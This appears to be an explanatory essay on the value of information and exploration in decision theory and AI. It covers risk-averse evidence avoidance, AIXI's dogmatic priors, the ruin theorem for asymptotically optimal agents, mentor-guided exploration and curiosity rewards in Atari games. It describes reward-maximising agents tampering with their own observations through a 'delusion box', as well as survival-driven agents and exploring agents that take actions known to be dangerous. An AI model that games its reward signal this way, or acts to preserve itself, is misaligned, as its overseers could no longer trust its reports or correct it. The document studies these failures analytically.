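The philosopher Lara Buchak drops the first of these. In her theory, an agent can rationally give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. An ordinary maximiser uses the chance itself as the weight, while a cautious agent might use the square of the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value.

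Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show how such an agent can refuse free information. The agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and chooses between two prize schemes. The safe scheme pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Under the squaring rule, the safe scheme is worth $1,000 and the risky one about $990 (0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000), so the agent prefers the safe one.

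Someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the risky scheme has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $2,000. The agent values that chance at about $1,653, so it would switch to the risky scheme. If the ticket isn't among the first 11, both schemes pay $1,000 and the choice doesn't matter. Accepting the offer therefore has the same results as choosing the risky scheme from the start. The agent has already ranked that scheme lower, so it declines the offer.

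Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that such an agent's possible gains from good evidence may not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. But caution can also make looking more valuable. By the squaring rule, opening box A blind is worth 3.6 to the cautious robot and following the cheap scanner is worth 6.4, so the scan is worth 2.8, compared with 2 for an ordinary robot.

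Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, an agent can also be rational to avoid evidence even if it cares only about having accurate beliefs.

In "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld ask which theories of choice never recommend paying to avoid free data. In a passage Neth quotes in *Rational Aversion to Information*, they say they know of only one, expected-utility theory for an agent with a single probability distribution that obeys the standard rules, including those for infinitely many possibilities. An agent that uses a range of probabilities may pay to avoid free data.

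We can see why if the robot has a third option, a courier who can bring a spare part worth 3 after the delay. An old indicator light also shows either A or B. The light might be right every time, wrong every time or anything in between, and the robot assigns no probability to any of these. It follows a cautious rule that Pettigrew discusses, picking the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest.

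Before it looks at the light, the robot values box A at 6, because the light's reliability doesn't affect where the part is. Suppose it then looks and the light shows A. The part is in A if the light is always right and in B if it is always wrong. Each box might now be worth 0, so the robot calls the courier and gets 3. The same happens if the light shows B. The robot can foresee this, so it would give up almost 3 units to keep the light covered.

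In both the lottery and the light case, the agent would do better if it could commit to a choice in advance. It would then have no reason to avoid the information, because it could look and still choose as planned.

Neth keeps expected utility but drops the assumption that the agent is certain of responding correctly. The correct response is to conditionalise, which means adopting the probabilities the agent had already assigned on the supposition that it would get this reading. Whether an agent will do that is a fact about the world, and Neth argues that even an agent that always conditionalises shouldn't be certain that it will. Suppose the repair robot suspects it might read the scanner's display backwards. It would then find the part only 20% of the time and expect 2. If it thinks the chance of this is more than one in three, it should refuse the scan and open A. Some AI systems would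 have grounds for such doubts, because language models that accepted a new year when asked about it mostly kept using verb tenses that fit the old one.

A system can also go wrong by taking true answers too literally. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask, its owner answers "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, you would decline, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. If you ask and take either answer literally, teal seems to have an even chance, so you accept. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it requires that the possible answers don't overlap. Someone who knew the owner's habits would work out that "teal or ochre" means ochre.

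### Rivals who know that the robot has looked

Looking can also change how others behave. Suppose the robot owns box A, which still has a 60% chance of containing the part, and can sell it unopened to a buyer who would get 12 units of use from the part. If neither has looked inside, the box is worth 6 to the robot and 7.2 to the buyer, so a sale at a price of 7 leaves both better off.

Now suppose the buyer knows that the robot has looked inside. If the buyer offers less than 10, the robot will sell only if the box is empty. If the buyer offers 10 or more, the robot will sell in either case, but the buyer would pay at least 10 for something worth 7.2 on average. So the buyer makes no offer, and the robot keeps a box worth 6 to it on average, which is 1 unit less than it would have had if it had not looked.

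If the robot could look in secret, it would keep a full box and sell an empty one for 7, for an average of 8.8. So the information is still useful to the robot, and the loss comes entirely from the buyer's reaction. Good's proof assumes that the options are worth the same whether or not the agent looks, but here looking removes the best option. The case of Gallow's paperclip maker, which accepted a loss to avoid hearing a prediction, is different because the prediction came first and no rival reacted to what the paperclip maker learned.

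An ordinary influence diagram can't properly represent the buyer, because it has only one decision-maker and treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes multi-agent influence diagrams, which give each party its own decisions and payoffs. Here, an arrow would run from the robot's decision to look to the buyer's decision about what to offer. A designer who left out this arrow would conclude that looking is always safe.

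### The work of deciding where to look

Good's theorem applies to information that takes no resources to obtain, but calculating what to look for always takes computation. To value a single scan, the robot has to work out what it would do after each possible reading. With ten sensors that each show one of two results, there are 1,024 combinations of readings to consider. This is one reason the diagram test is useful. Carey and colleagues point out that ruling out useless observations beforehand leaves a system with exponentially fewer policies to search.

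Considering one look at a time would be quicker, but it can make the robot miss useful combinations of looks. For the robot that is 90% sure of box A, one cheap scan is worth nothing, but two independent scans are worth something, because if both point to B, the part is more likely to be there. There is a 6.4% chance that the part is in B and both scans point to B, and a 3.6% chance that the part is in A and both scans point to B. Switching to B after two such readings therefore gains the robot 0.28 units on average, or 14 if the choice applies to 50 vans. A robot that considered only whether the next scan was worth running would never run the first one. It would have to consider combinations of looks, and 20 possible looks have more than a million combinations.

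The robot also can't tell whether a calculation will be worth the time until it has done at least part of it. It could first estimate the value of calculating, but that estimate takes time too. At some point it has to stop and act on a rule of thumb or a habit. Neth's example is a driver approaching a red light, who shouldn't think for long before braking.

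## AIXI, an ideal learner that can refuse to explore

The repair robot knew the part was in one of two boxes, and knew the odds. A newly trained system often has no such list of possibilities. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts from almost complete ignorance and has unlimited time to calculate. Nobody can build it, but theorists use it to work out how an ideal learner would behave. They have found that it may never try the action that would have brought it the most reward.

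*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains that AIXI combines two older ideas. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the true probabilities, as in backgammon. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, covers unknown probabilities, but only where the agent can't influence events, as in weather forecasting. AIXI has to learn the probabilities while its own actions affect what it observes.

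### The formula

An environment, in this theory, is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. Hutter (2016), in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, gives a short form of the definition:

AIXI = the policy π that maximises Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

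AIXI is the policy that scores highest when its results in every computable environment are added up. In each environment ν, a policy π scores V(π, ν), the total reward it would collect there on average, multiplied by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the totals finite. In the examples below, the totals are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step forever is worth 0.5.

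The factor 2^(−K(ν)) is AIXI's prior, its degree of belief in each environment before it observes anything. Each extra bit of K(ν) halves that belief. Suppose a 10-bit program simulates a corridor whose light is always on, and a 14-bit program simulates one whose light goes off at every fifth step. AIXI starts out believing in the steady light 16 times as strongly. If the light goes off at step five, its belief in the steady light falls to zero. In general, AIXI multiplies its belief in each environment by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation, then rescales the beliefs so they add up to 1. The formula has no separate term for this updating because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible series of observations.

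### Exploring without a drive to explore

The formula doesn't reward novelty, but AIXI will often explore anyway because what it learns can raise its later rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with bonuses that designers add for novelty. AIXI explores only where it expects the result to be useful, and it stops once it is certain enough.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) includes a small example that can be pictured as two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives nothing until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the right lever never giving a reward and 25% to it giving one from the start, and spreads the other 25% over later starting points. It values reward at each step 90% as much as reward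 at the step before.

If the agent only ever pulls the left lever, it gets 0.5. Suppose instead that it pulls the right lever once and goes back to the left if nothing comes out. It then has a 25% chance of getting 1 for ever. Otherwise it wastes one step and then gets 0.5 for ever, which is worth 0.45. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should try the right lever. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare 0.25 with 0.5 and keep pulling the left lever. The agent therefore explores because it plans ahead, and in particular because it plans to use whatever the first pull reveals.

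The same reasoning eventually leads the agent to stop exploring. If it pulls the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another pull is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent goes back to the left lever for good and never finds out if the right lever starts giving rewards at step 5,000.

### How a mistaken belief can last for ever

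The agent with the levers can undo a bad choice. Suppose another agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for staying in a room, and the only exit is a door that locks behind it. The agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that the reward on the far side is always 0, and a 0.4 probability that it is always 1. Going through has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays.

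Staying in the room gives the agent no evidence about the far side, because it expects a reward of 0.5 in the room whether the far side gives 0 or 1. After a million steps, it still assigns probability 0.6 to the far side giving nothing. If the far side in fact gives 1, the agent will get half the reward it could have had, forever, despite making no calculation errors. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected result does not apply here, because the agent can't look through the door before deciding whether to go through.

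The agent's choice depends heavily on the lock. If the agent could come back after one step, and each step again counted for 90% of the one before, going through would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67. Going through would be worthwhile even if the agent saw only a one-in-ten chance that the far side was good.

The 0.6 in this example is arbitrary. AIXI's prior was meant to avoid arbitrary numbers by favoring simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For a system that only predicts, the choice of language matters little because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

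Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as walking in circles. They then describe an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else, an outcome they call hell. In a suitably chosen programming language, this environment has a very short program, so AIXI assigns it a high probability from the start. They call the resulting prior a dogmatic prior.

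The designer of the language can choose how bad the policy must get before AIXI abandons it. If the threshold is 0.1 a step, AIXI believes with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, that leaving the circle leads to hell. This belief stays at 91% while AIXI walks in circles, because the normal world and the one with hell in it produce the same observations until it leaves. Leaving is therefore worth at most about 0.09 a step, even if the normal world would give the maximum reward afterwards. AIXI keeps walking in circles as long as it expects more than 0.1 a step from doing so.

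With a prior of this kind, AIXI can do worse than chance at guessing whether the next digit is 0 or 1. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not get stuck, because the threat of hell later on would not affect its choice.

Leike and Hutter regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation between the new language and an ordinary one would not rule out the dogmatic language when its policy is simple. For a threshold of 0.1, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only four extra bits. Translating in the other direction mainly requires describing the ordinary language and the policy, and a policy such as "walk in circles"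 has a short description.

Theorists once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can remain wrong about everything else. Leike and Hutter mention, however, that AIXI does end up acting optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead over time.

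### An agent that wants only to know

One remedy is to make learning the agent's final goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards, because its aim is knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, extended the idea to environments that involve chance. Their agent plans as AIXI does, but its utility is the information it gains, measured by how much an observation changes its beliefs about which environment it is in.

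The agent in the room now gains nothing by staying. Going through the door would settle a 60/40 question, giving the agent about 0.97 bits of information, so it would go if there were nothing else to learn.

A knowledge-seeking agent needs the right measure of information. An earlier version sought observations it could not predict, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts such an agent. For example, a fair coin would give it one bit of surprise per toss for ever. The later agent gains nothing from the coin once it knows the coin is fair, because further tosses don't change its beliefs about the world.

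Orseau and his co-authors showed that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never do. The agent also avoids traps it could not escape. This makes sense for an agent that does not seek reward, because a trap would cut it off from everything it has not yet seen.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, found another advantage of seeking knowledge. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner. Agents that want to reach a fixed goal or predict their observations correctly would use the box too. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently,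 because observations it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world outside the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and can only fall. They argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, for much the same reason that the agent in the room does not open the door.

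An agent whose only goal is knowledge has no interest in any other task. If it went through the door and found a reward of 1 on the far side, it would have no reason to stay and collect it. If a factory owner installed one to make paperclips, it would study the factory rather than try to make paperclips.

### Agents that keep exploring

The other remedy keeps reward as the goal and adds exploration. Theorists judge such agents by asymptotic optimality, which concerns the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best it could do from its current position. In every computable environment, the strong form requires this gap to shrink to zero over time, while the weak form requires this only of the average gap over the agent's life.

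Acting at random now and then is not enough. Cohen and his co-authors point out that an epsilon-greedy agent whose random actions become rarer may miss something that becomes visible at ever longer intervals. They discuss three agents that do meet the standard:

- The Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. It is weakly optimal.
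- BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and the amount shrinks over time. It is also weakly optimal.
- Inq is strongly optimal if it discounts later rewards in the usual way. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes how it sets out on "expeditions" of various lengths, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

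In the room with the locking door, a Thompson sampling agent has a 40% chance on each draw of picking the hypothesis that the far side is good, in which case it goes through. After ten draws, it has a 0.6% chance of still being in the room. So it will almost certainly find out what is on the far side, but by its own estimate it will probably get nothing for the rest of its existence. The definition still counts it as optimal, because once it is trapped no other action would do better. Leike and Hutter had already objected to the standard on these grounds, and noted that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

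### Why guaranteed learning ends in ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this objection into a theorem. It covers any agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Its one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads towards almost maximal rewards forever. An agent on such a course could safely stop exploring, since it would have nothing left to gain.

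Under these conditions, they proved that for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations from which some fixed course of action would bring it about with at least some minimum probability. They apply this result to the agent's own destruction. An agent that is never destroyed must at some point have lost the ability to destroy itself, and Cohen and his co-authors call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program does not need that ability, but an autopilot that is unable to crash the aircraft has little control over it. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the event may remain accessible on increasingly rare occasions.

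The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 50 times with poor results. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward for ever. The agent has promised to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up after 50 attempts. The same applies after any other number, so it must try everything endlessly, as long as the situation for trying it keeps coming up.
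2. If one of the things it tries has a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. With endless attempts, it falls to zero.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought he probably couldn't fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

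The theorem gives no date for the agent's end, and it does not apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and his co-authors think AIXI's willingness to stop exploring looks reasonable given their result. A reader of Cohen's online post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why he did not simply recommend agents like AIXI. He replied that how much they explore depends entirely on the prior. Almost any policy is best under some prior, so such an agent might still strike the wrong balance between learning and safety.

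### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In the post, Cohen advises that an agent should not explore at all, and that a person or another trusted party should do it instead. The paper proposes an agent called Mentee that works this way. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes lets a mentor choose. It does so more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behavior.

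Cohen and his co-authors assumed that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages. They proved that the probability of it handing control to the mentor falls to zero, because it starts with a finite amount to learn, and that its expected reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. Both results hold even if the mentor is bad at the task.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and the three exploring agents (Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent). It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The exploring agents kept exploring until they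 fell into traps.

The grid suits Mentee because the mentor there never makes a fatal mistake. If a mentor in the room with the locking door always stayed put, Mentee could learn that the mentor stays, but not what is on the far side. It would then be guaranteed a reward of only 0.5 per step. Mentee can also cause a disaster while pursuing reward rather than exploring, if it wrongly thinks an action is safe. Cohen and his co-authors therefore claim only that its exploration is safe.

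They prefer a mentor who can spot and block dangerous actions, if one is available. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes those actions.

### What applies to systems that people can build

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, where t is the time limit and l is the length limit in bits. Even at 100 bits, 2^l is more than 10^30.

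Genewein and colleagues explain that training a large network to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts. They leave open how far such models, or the software developers build around them, also plan as AIXI does. AIXI tries the right lever because it plans to use the result, and a system that predicts equally well but doesn't plan lacks that reason to seek information.

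The theorem about ruin does not apply directly to trained AI systems, because it concerns agents that can't rule out any computable world, and developers don't promise that their systems will learn to act optimally in all of them. One reader raised this objection with Cohen, arguing that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

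The lesson about beliefs applies better to trained systems, because it doesn't depend on infinite time or computation. A trained system gets its starting beliefs from its training. If it mistakenly believes that an unfamiliar action is disastrous, it will avoid that action even if its goal is exactly right, and its own experience will never correct the belief. But unlike the agent in the room, it can read a manual or ask someone who has been through the door, and its developers can add other people's experience to its training data.

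Developers sometimes discourage departures from familiar behaviour on purpose. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe how they train language models with a penalty for straying from a trusted policy, in this case the model's earlier text-predicting behaviour. The penalty works a little like a dogmatic prior, since the expected extra reward from a new way of acting has to outweigh the penalty.

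The setting in which a system learns to explore also matters. Much of the research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. This is nearly true in a video game that restarts after each death, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter warn that methods that rely on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world. They draw a comparison with parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to tell which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

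## Game-playing agents rewarded for curiosity

AIXI explores only when it expects what it finds to increase its reward. Engineers who train real agents can rarely calculate how much exploring would help, so many add a reward for novelty instead. They have done most of this work in video games.

Much of the research has centred on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer moves through underground rooms full of traps. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down ladders, catch a rope, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, which earns the first points. An agent that gets as far as the skull and dies has the same score as one that never moved, so reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from until the agent reaches the key by chance.

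In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program that presses buttons at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The first level has 24 rooms. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) noted that most earlier agents averaged close to zero points and never saw most of those rooms.

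### Adding a reward for novelty

The usual remedy is to change what the agent trains on. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the standard formula:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the task reward is the points the agent scores. The training code also calculates an intrinsic reward for novelty and multiplies it by β, a weight that the designers choose. If β is 0.1, ten units of intrinsic reward count as much as one unit of task reward.

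An agent can neglect its task if the reward for novelty is weighted too heavily. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, tested this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The shortest path to the coin maximises the task reward, but with enough weight on novelty, the agent earns more total reward by avoiding the coin and visiting all the other squares. The conflict would disappear if the game continued after the coin, because the agent could then collect it first and explore afterwards.

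### How to measure novelty

The simplest way to reward curiosity is to count how often the agent has been in each situation and give a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. This works on a small board but not on a screen with thousands of pixels, where almost no picture appears twice, so nearly every count stays at zero.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated the count. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen, then measured how much that probability rose after they trained the model on that screen once more. A large rise means the screen was unfamiliar. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the estimated count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 2% to 3% gives a count of about 2, while a rise from 2% to 2.01% gives a count of about 196.

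The bonus was 0.05/√(count + 0.01), or 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. With it, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms consistently, and one run reached 6,600 points.

Another measure is prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward the agent when it can't predict the consequences of its actions:

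1. The agent takes an action.
2. A prediction network guesses what the next screen will be like.
3. The training code compares the guess with the real screen, and the size of the error becomes the intrinsic reward.
4. The prediction network trains on what happened, so a similar event brings less reward next time.

If the network had to predict every pixel, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would collect reward forever, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues had the network predict a compressed description of the screen instead. A second network learns which details to keep by being trained to identify the agent's action from the screens before and after it. The leaves don't help identify the action, so the network isn't trained to include them in the description.

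Pathak and colleagues tested the method on Doom and Super Mario Bros. In the hardest Doom test, the only reward was for finding a vest at least 350 steps away. An agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it in two of three runs. In an easier version, the curious agent still succeeded every time when white noise filled 40% of its view. In Mario, where it got no game reward, it crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because an agent that dies sees little of the game.

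Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents whose only reward was their prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents collected more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how their networks encoded the screen. They received no signal that a life had ended, but they learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict well. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis game Pong, the rallies became so long that the Atari software broke down.

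Burda and colleagues think the scores rose because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so the result may not carry over to tasks that nobody designed to be interesting. Even in some games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Random network distillation, the third measure, detects unfamiliar screens without predicting the future. It uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second is trained on the screens the agent visits to produce the same numbers, which it can learn only for the kinds of screen it has seen. Its error is low on familiar screens and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

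With this bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points after almost two billion frames of play, compared with 4,753 for an average human. The same training algorithm averaged 2,497 without the bonus, so better training had already raised scores well above zero, and the novelty reward accounts for the rest of the gain.

The method still found no points in another Atari game, Pitfall!. It also struggled with the last room of the first level in Montezuma's Revenge, which is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, so the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and save the keys. According to Burda and colleagues, the bonus for doing this was too small, and the agent only rarely found the solution by chance.

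### Going back before exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attributed the failures of earlier methods to two weaknesses. An agent can forget how to reach a promising place, and it can fail to get back there because it keeps experimenting on the way. For example, if experimenting has a 1% chance of killing the agent at each of 300 steps, the agent will arrive only about 5% of the time.

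Their method, Go-Explore, separates the return from the exploring:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to them, treating similar screens as one situation.
2. It picks a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, and restores the saved state of the game.
3. It takes random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive.
4. Afterwards, it trains a policy on its best recorded runs, in a version of the game with random disturbances, so that the policy can play without saved states.

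Go-Explore's policies averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers also supplied the room number, the explorer's position, the level and the keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In a simulated robot task, an agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed to explore. Restoring a saved state is possible only in a simulator, but Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a policy to return to earlier states.

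DeepMind's Agent57 adds a novelty reward to the game score and varies its weight across 32 policies, from highly exploratory to purely exploitative. The reward combines novelty within the current game with long-term novelty, which it measures by random network distillation. A controller tends to select the policies that have recently earned the most points. In several games, it began with exploratory policies and moved to more exploitative ones as training went on.

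| Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Most agents before 2016 | close to 0 |
| Estimated visit counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| 2018 training algorithm, no bonus | 2,497 |
| Same algorithm, prediction error | 400 |
| Same algorithm, random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

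Test conditions differed between studies, so small gaps in the table mean little. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's tests involved less randomness than theirs, and a larger run of random network distillation had already averaged 10,070. Agent57's main achievement was being the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

### The noisy television

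The score of 400 for prediction error looks odd, given how well the method did in Doom and Mario. When Burda and colleagues watched the agent, they saw it going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the last button press at random. Near the edge of a room, a repeated press could carry the agent into the next room, so it could never predict which room it would see. Moving between the rooms therefore kept producing reward, and the agent had little reason to go anywhere else.

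Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an example that Pathak and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Such an agent could watch a screen of white noise forever, much as the early knowledge-seeking agent would keep watching tosses of a fair coin.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. Having the agent ignore details that don't reveal its actions doesn't help here, because a change of channel does reveal what the agent just did.

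Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward learning progress instead of error. Bellemare and colleagues define learning progress as the error before a new piece of information minus the error after it. Suppose an agent visits a television and a maze four times each:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Total error | Total fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
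| Maze | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets 4.0 from the television and 1.9 from the maze, so it learns to watch television. If it is rewarded for the fall in error instead, it gets nothing from the television and 0.8 from the maze. After the fourth visit, it can get little more reward from the maze, so it has a reason to leave there too.

Rewarding progress is hard in practice. To measure it, the training code has to compare predictions before and after each learning step, and Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do this with large networks. Progress can also be slow to appear. If the error on a difficult puzzle stays at 0.9 for three visits and then drops to 0.2, the agent gets no reward for the first three and may leave before the drop. Dubey and Griffiths (2017) similarly object in *A rational analysis of curiosity* that an agent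 surrounded only by very difficult tasks would not be curious about any of them.

Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because the numbers it has to predict are determined entirely by the current screen. But a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching for a long time. Another approach estimates how much of the prediction error is noise and subtracts it. For the television above, that would leave 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test of this approach in a grid world. The new agent explored about as well as one that used plain prediction error when there was no television. Adding a television made the prediction-error agent visit far fewer places but had almost no effect on the new agent.

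### Recent work on the form of the reward

Designers have mostly chosen intrinsic rewards by trying them out. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, ask which forms are justified in principle. They require the reward to depend on the information the agent has, not on how the agent represents it. They prove that the reward must then depend on how rare a state is in the agent's experience, and that each further increase in rarity must add less than the one before.

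Nedergaard and Morales Araya measure a state's rarity as 1 divided by the share of its time the agent spends there. A room that takes up 1% of the agent's time has a rarity of 100, and one that takes up 4% has a rarity of 25. If the reward is the square root of rarity, the rewards for the two rooms are 10 and 5, which matches the square-root rule for visit counts. If it is the natural logarithm, they are 4.6 and 3.2, which corresponds to an older method that spreads the agent's time as evenly as possible. Nedergaard and Morales Araya show that both rewards belong to a family whose members differ only in one number.

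Pixel-prediction error doesn't meet their requirement, because it can change when someone repaints the walls. But their result leaves open what should count as a separate state. If every screen of static counts as a new one, rewarding rarity will still draw the agent to the television.

Researchers have also used intrinsic rewards to train language models. In *CDE* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and added two bonuses to the reward, one for answers to which the model assigned a low probability and one for cases where several estimates of the expected reward disagreed. The bonuses raised scores by about three points on problems from AIME, an American school competition.

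### The dark room

An agent that seeks out prediction error may get stuck watching a television. The theory that brains minimise surprise has the reverse problem. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things act and perceive to keep their free energy low. Free energy is a quantity that is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability the creature's model of the world assigned to it. An empty dark room is about as predictable as a place can be, so the theory seems to imply that animals should find one and stay there.

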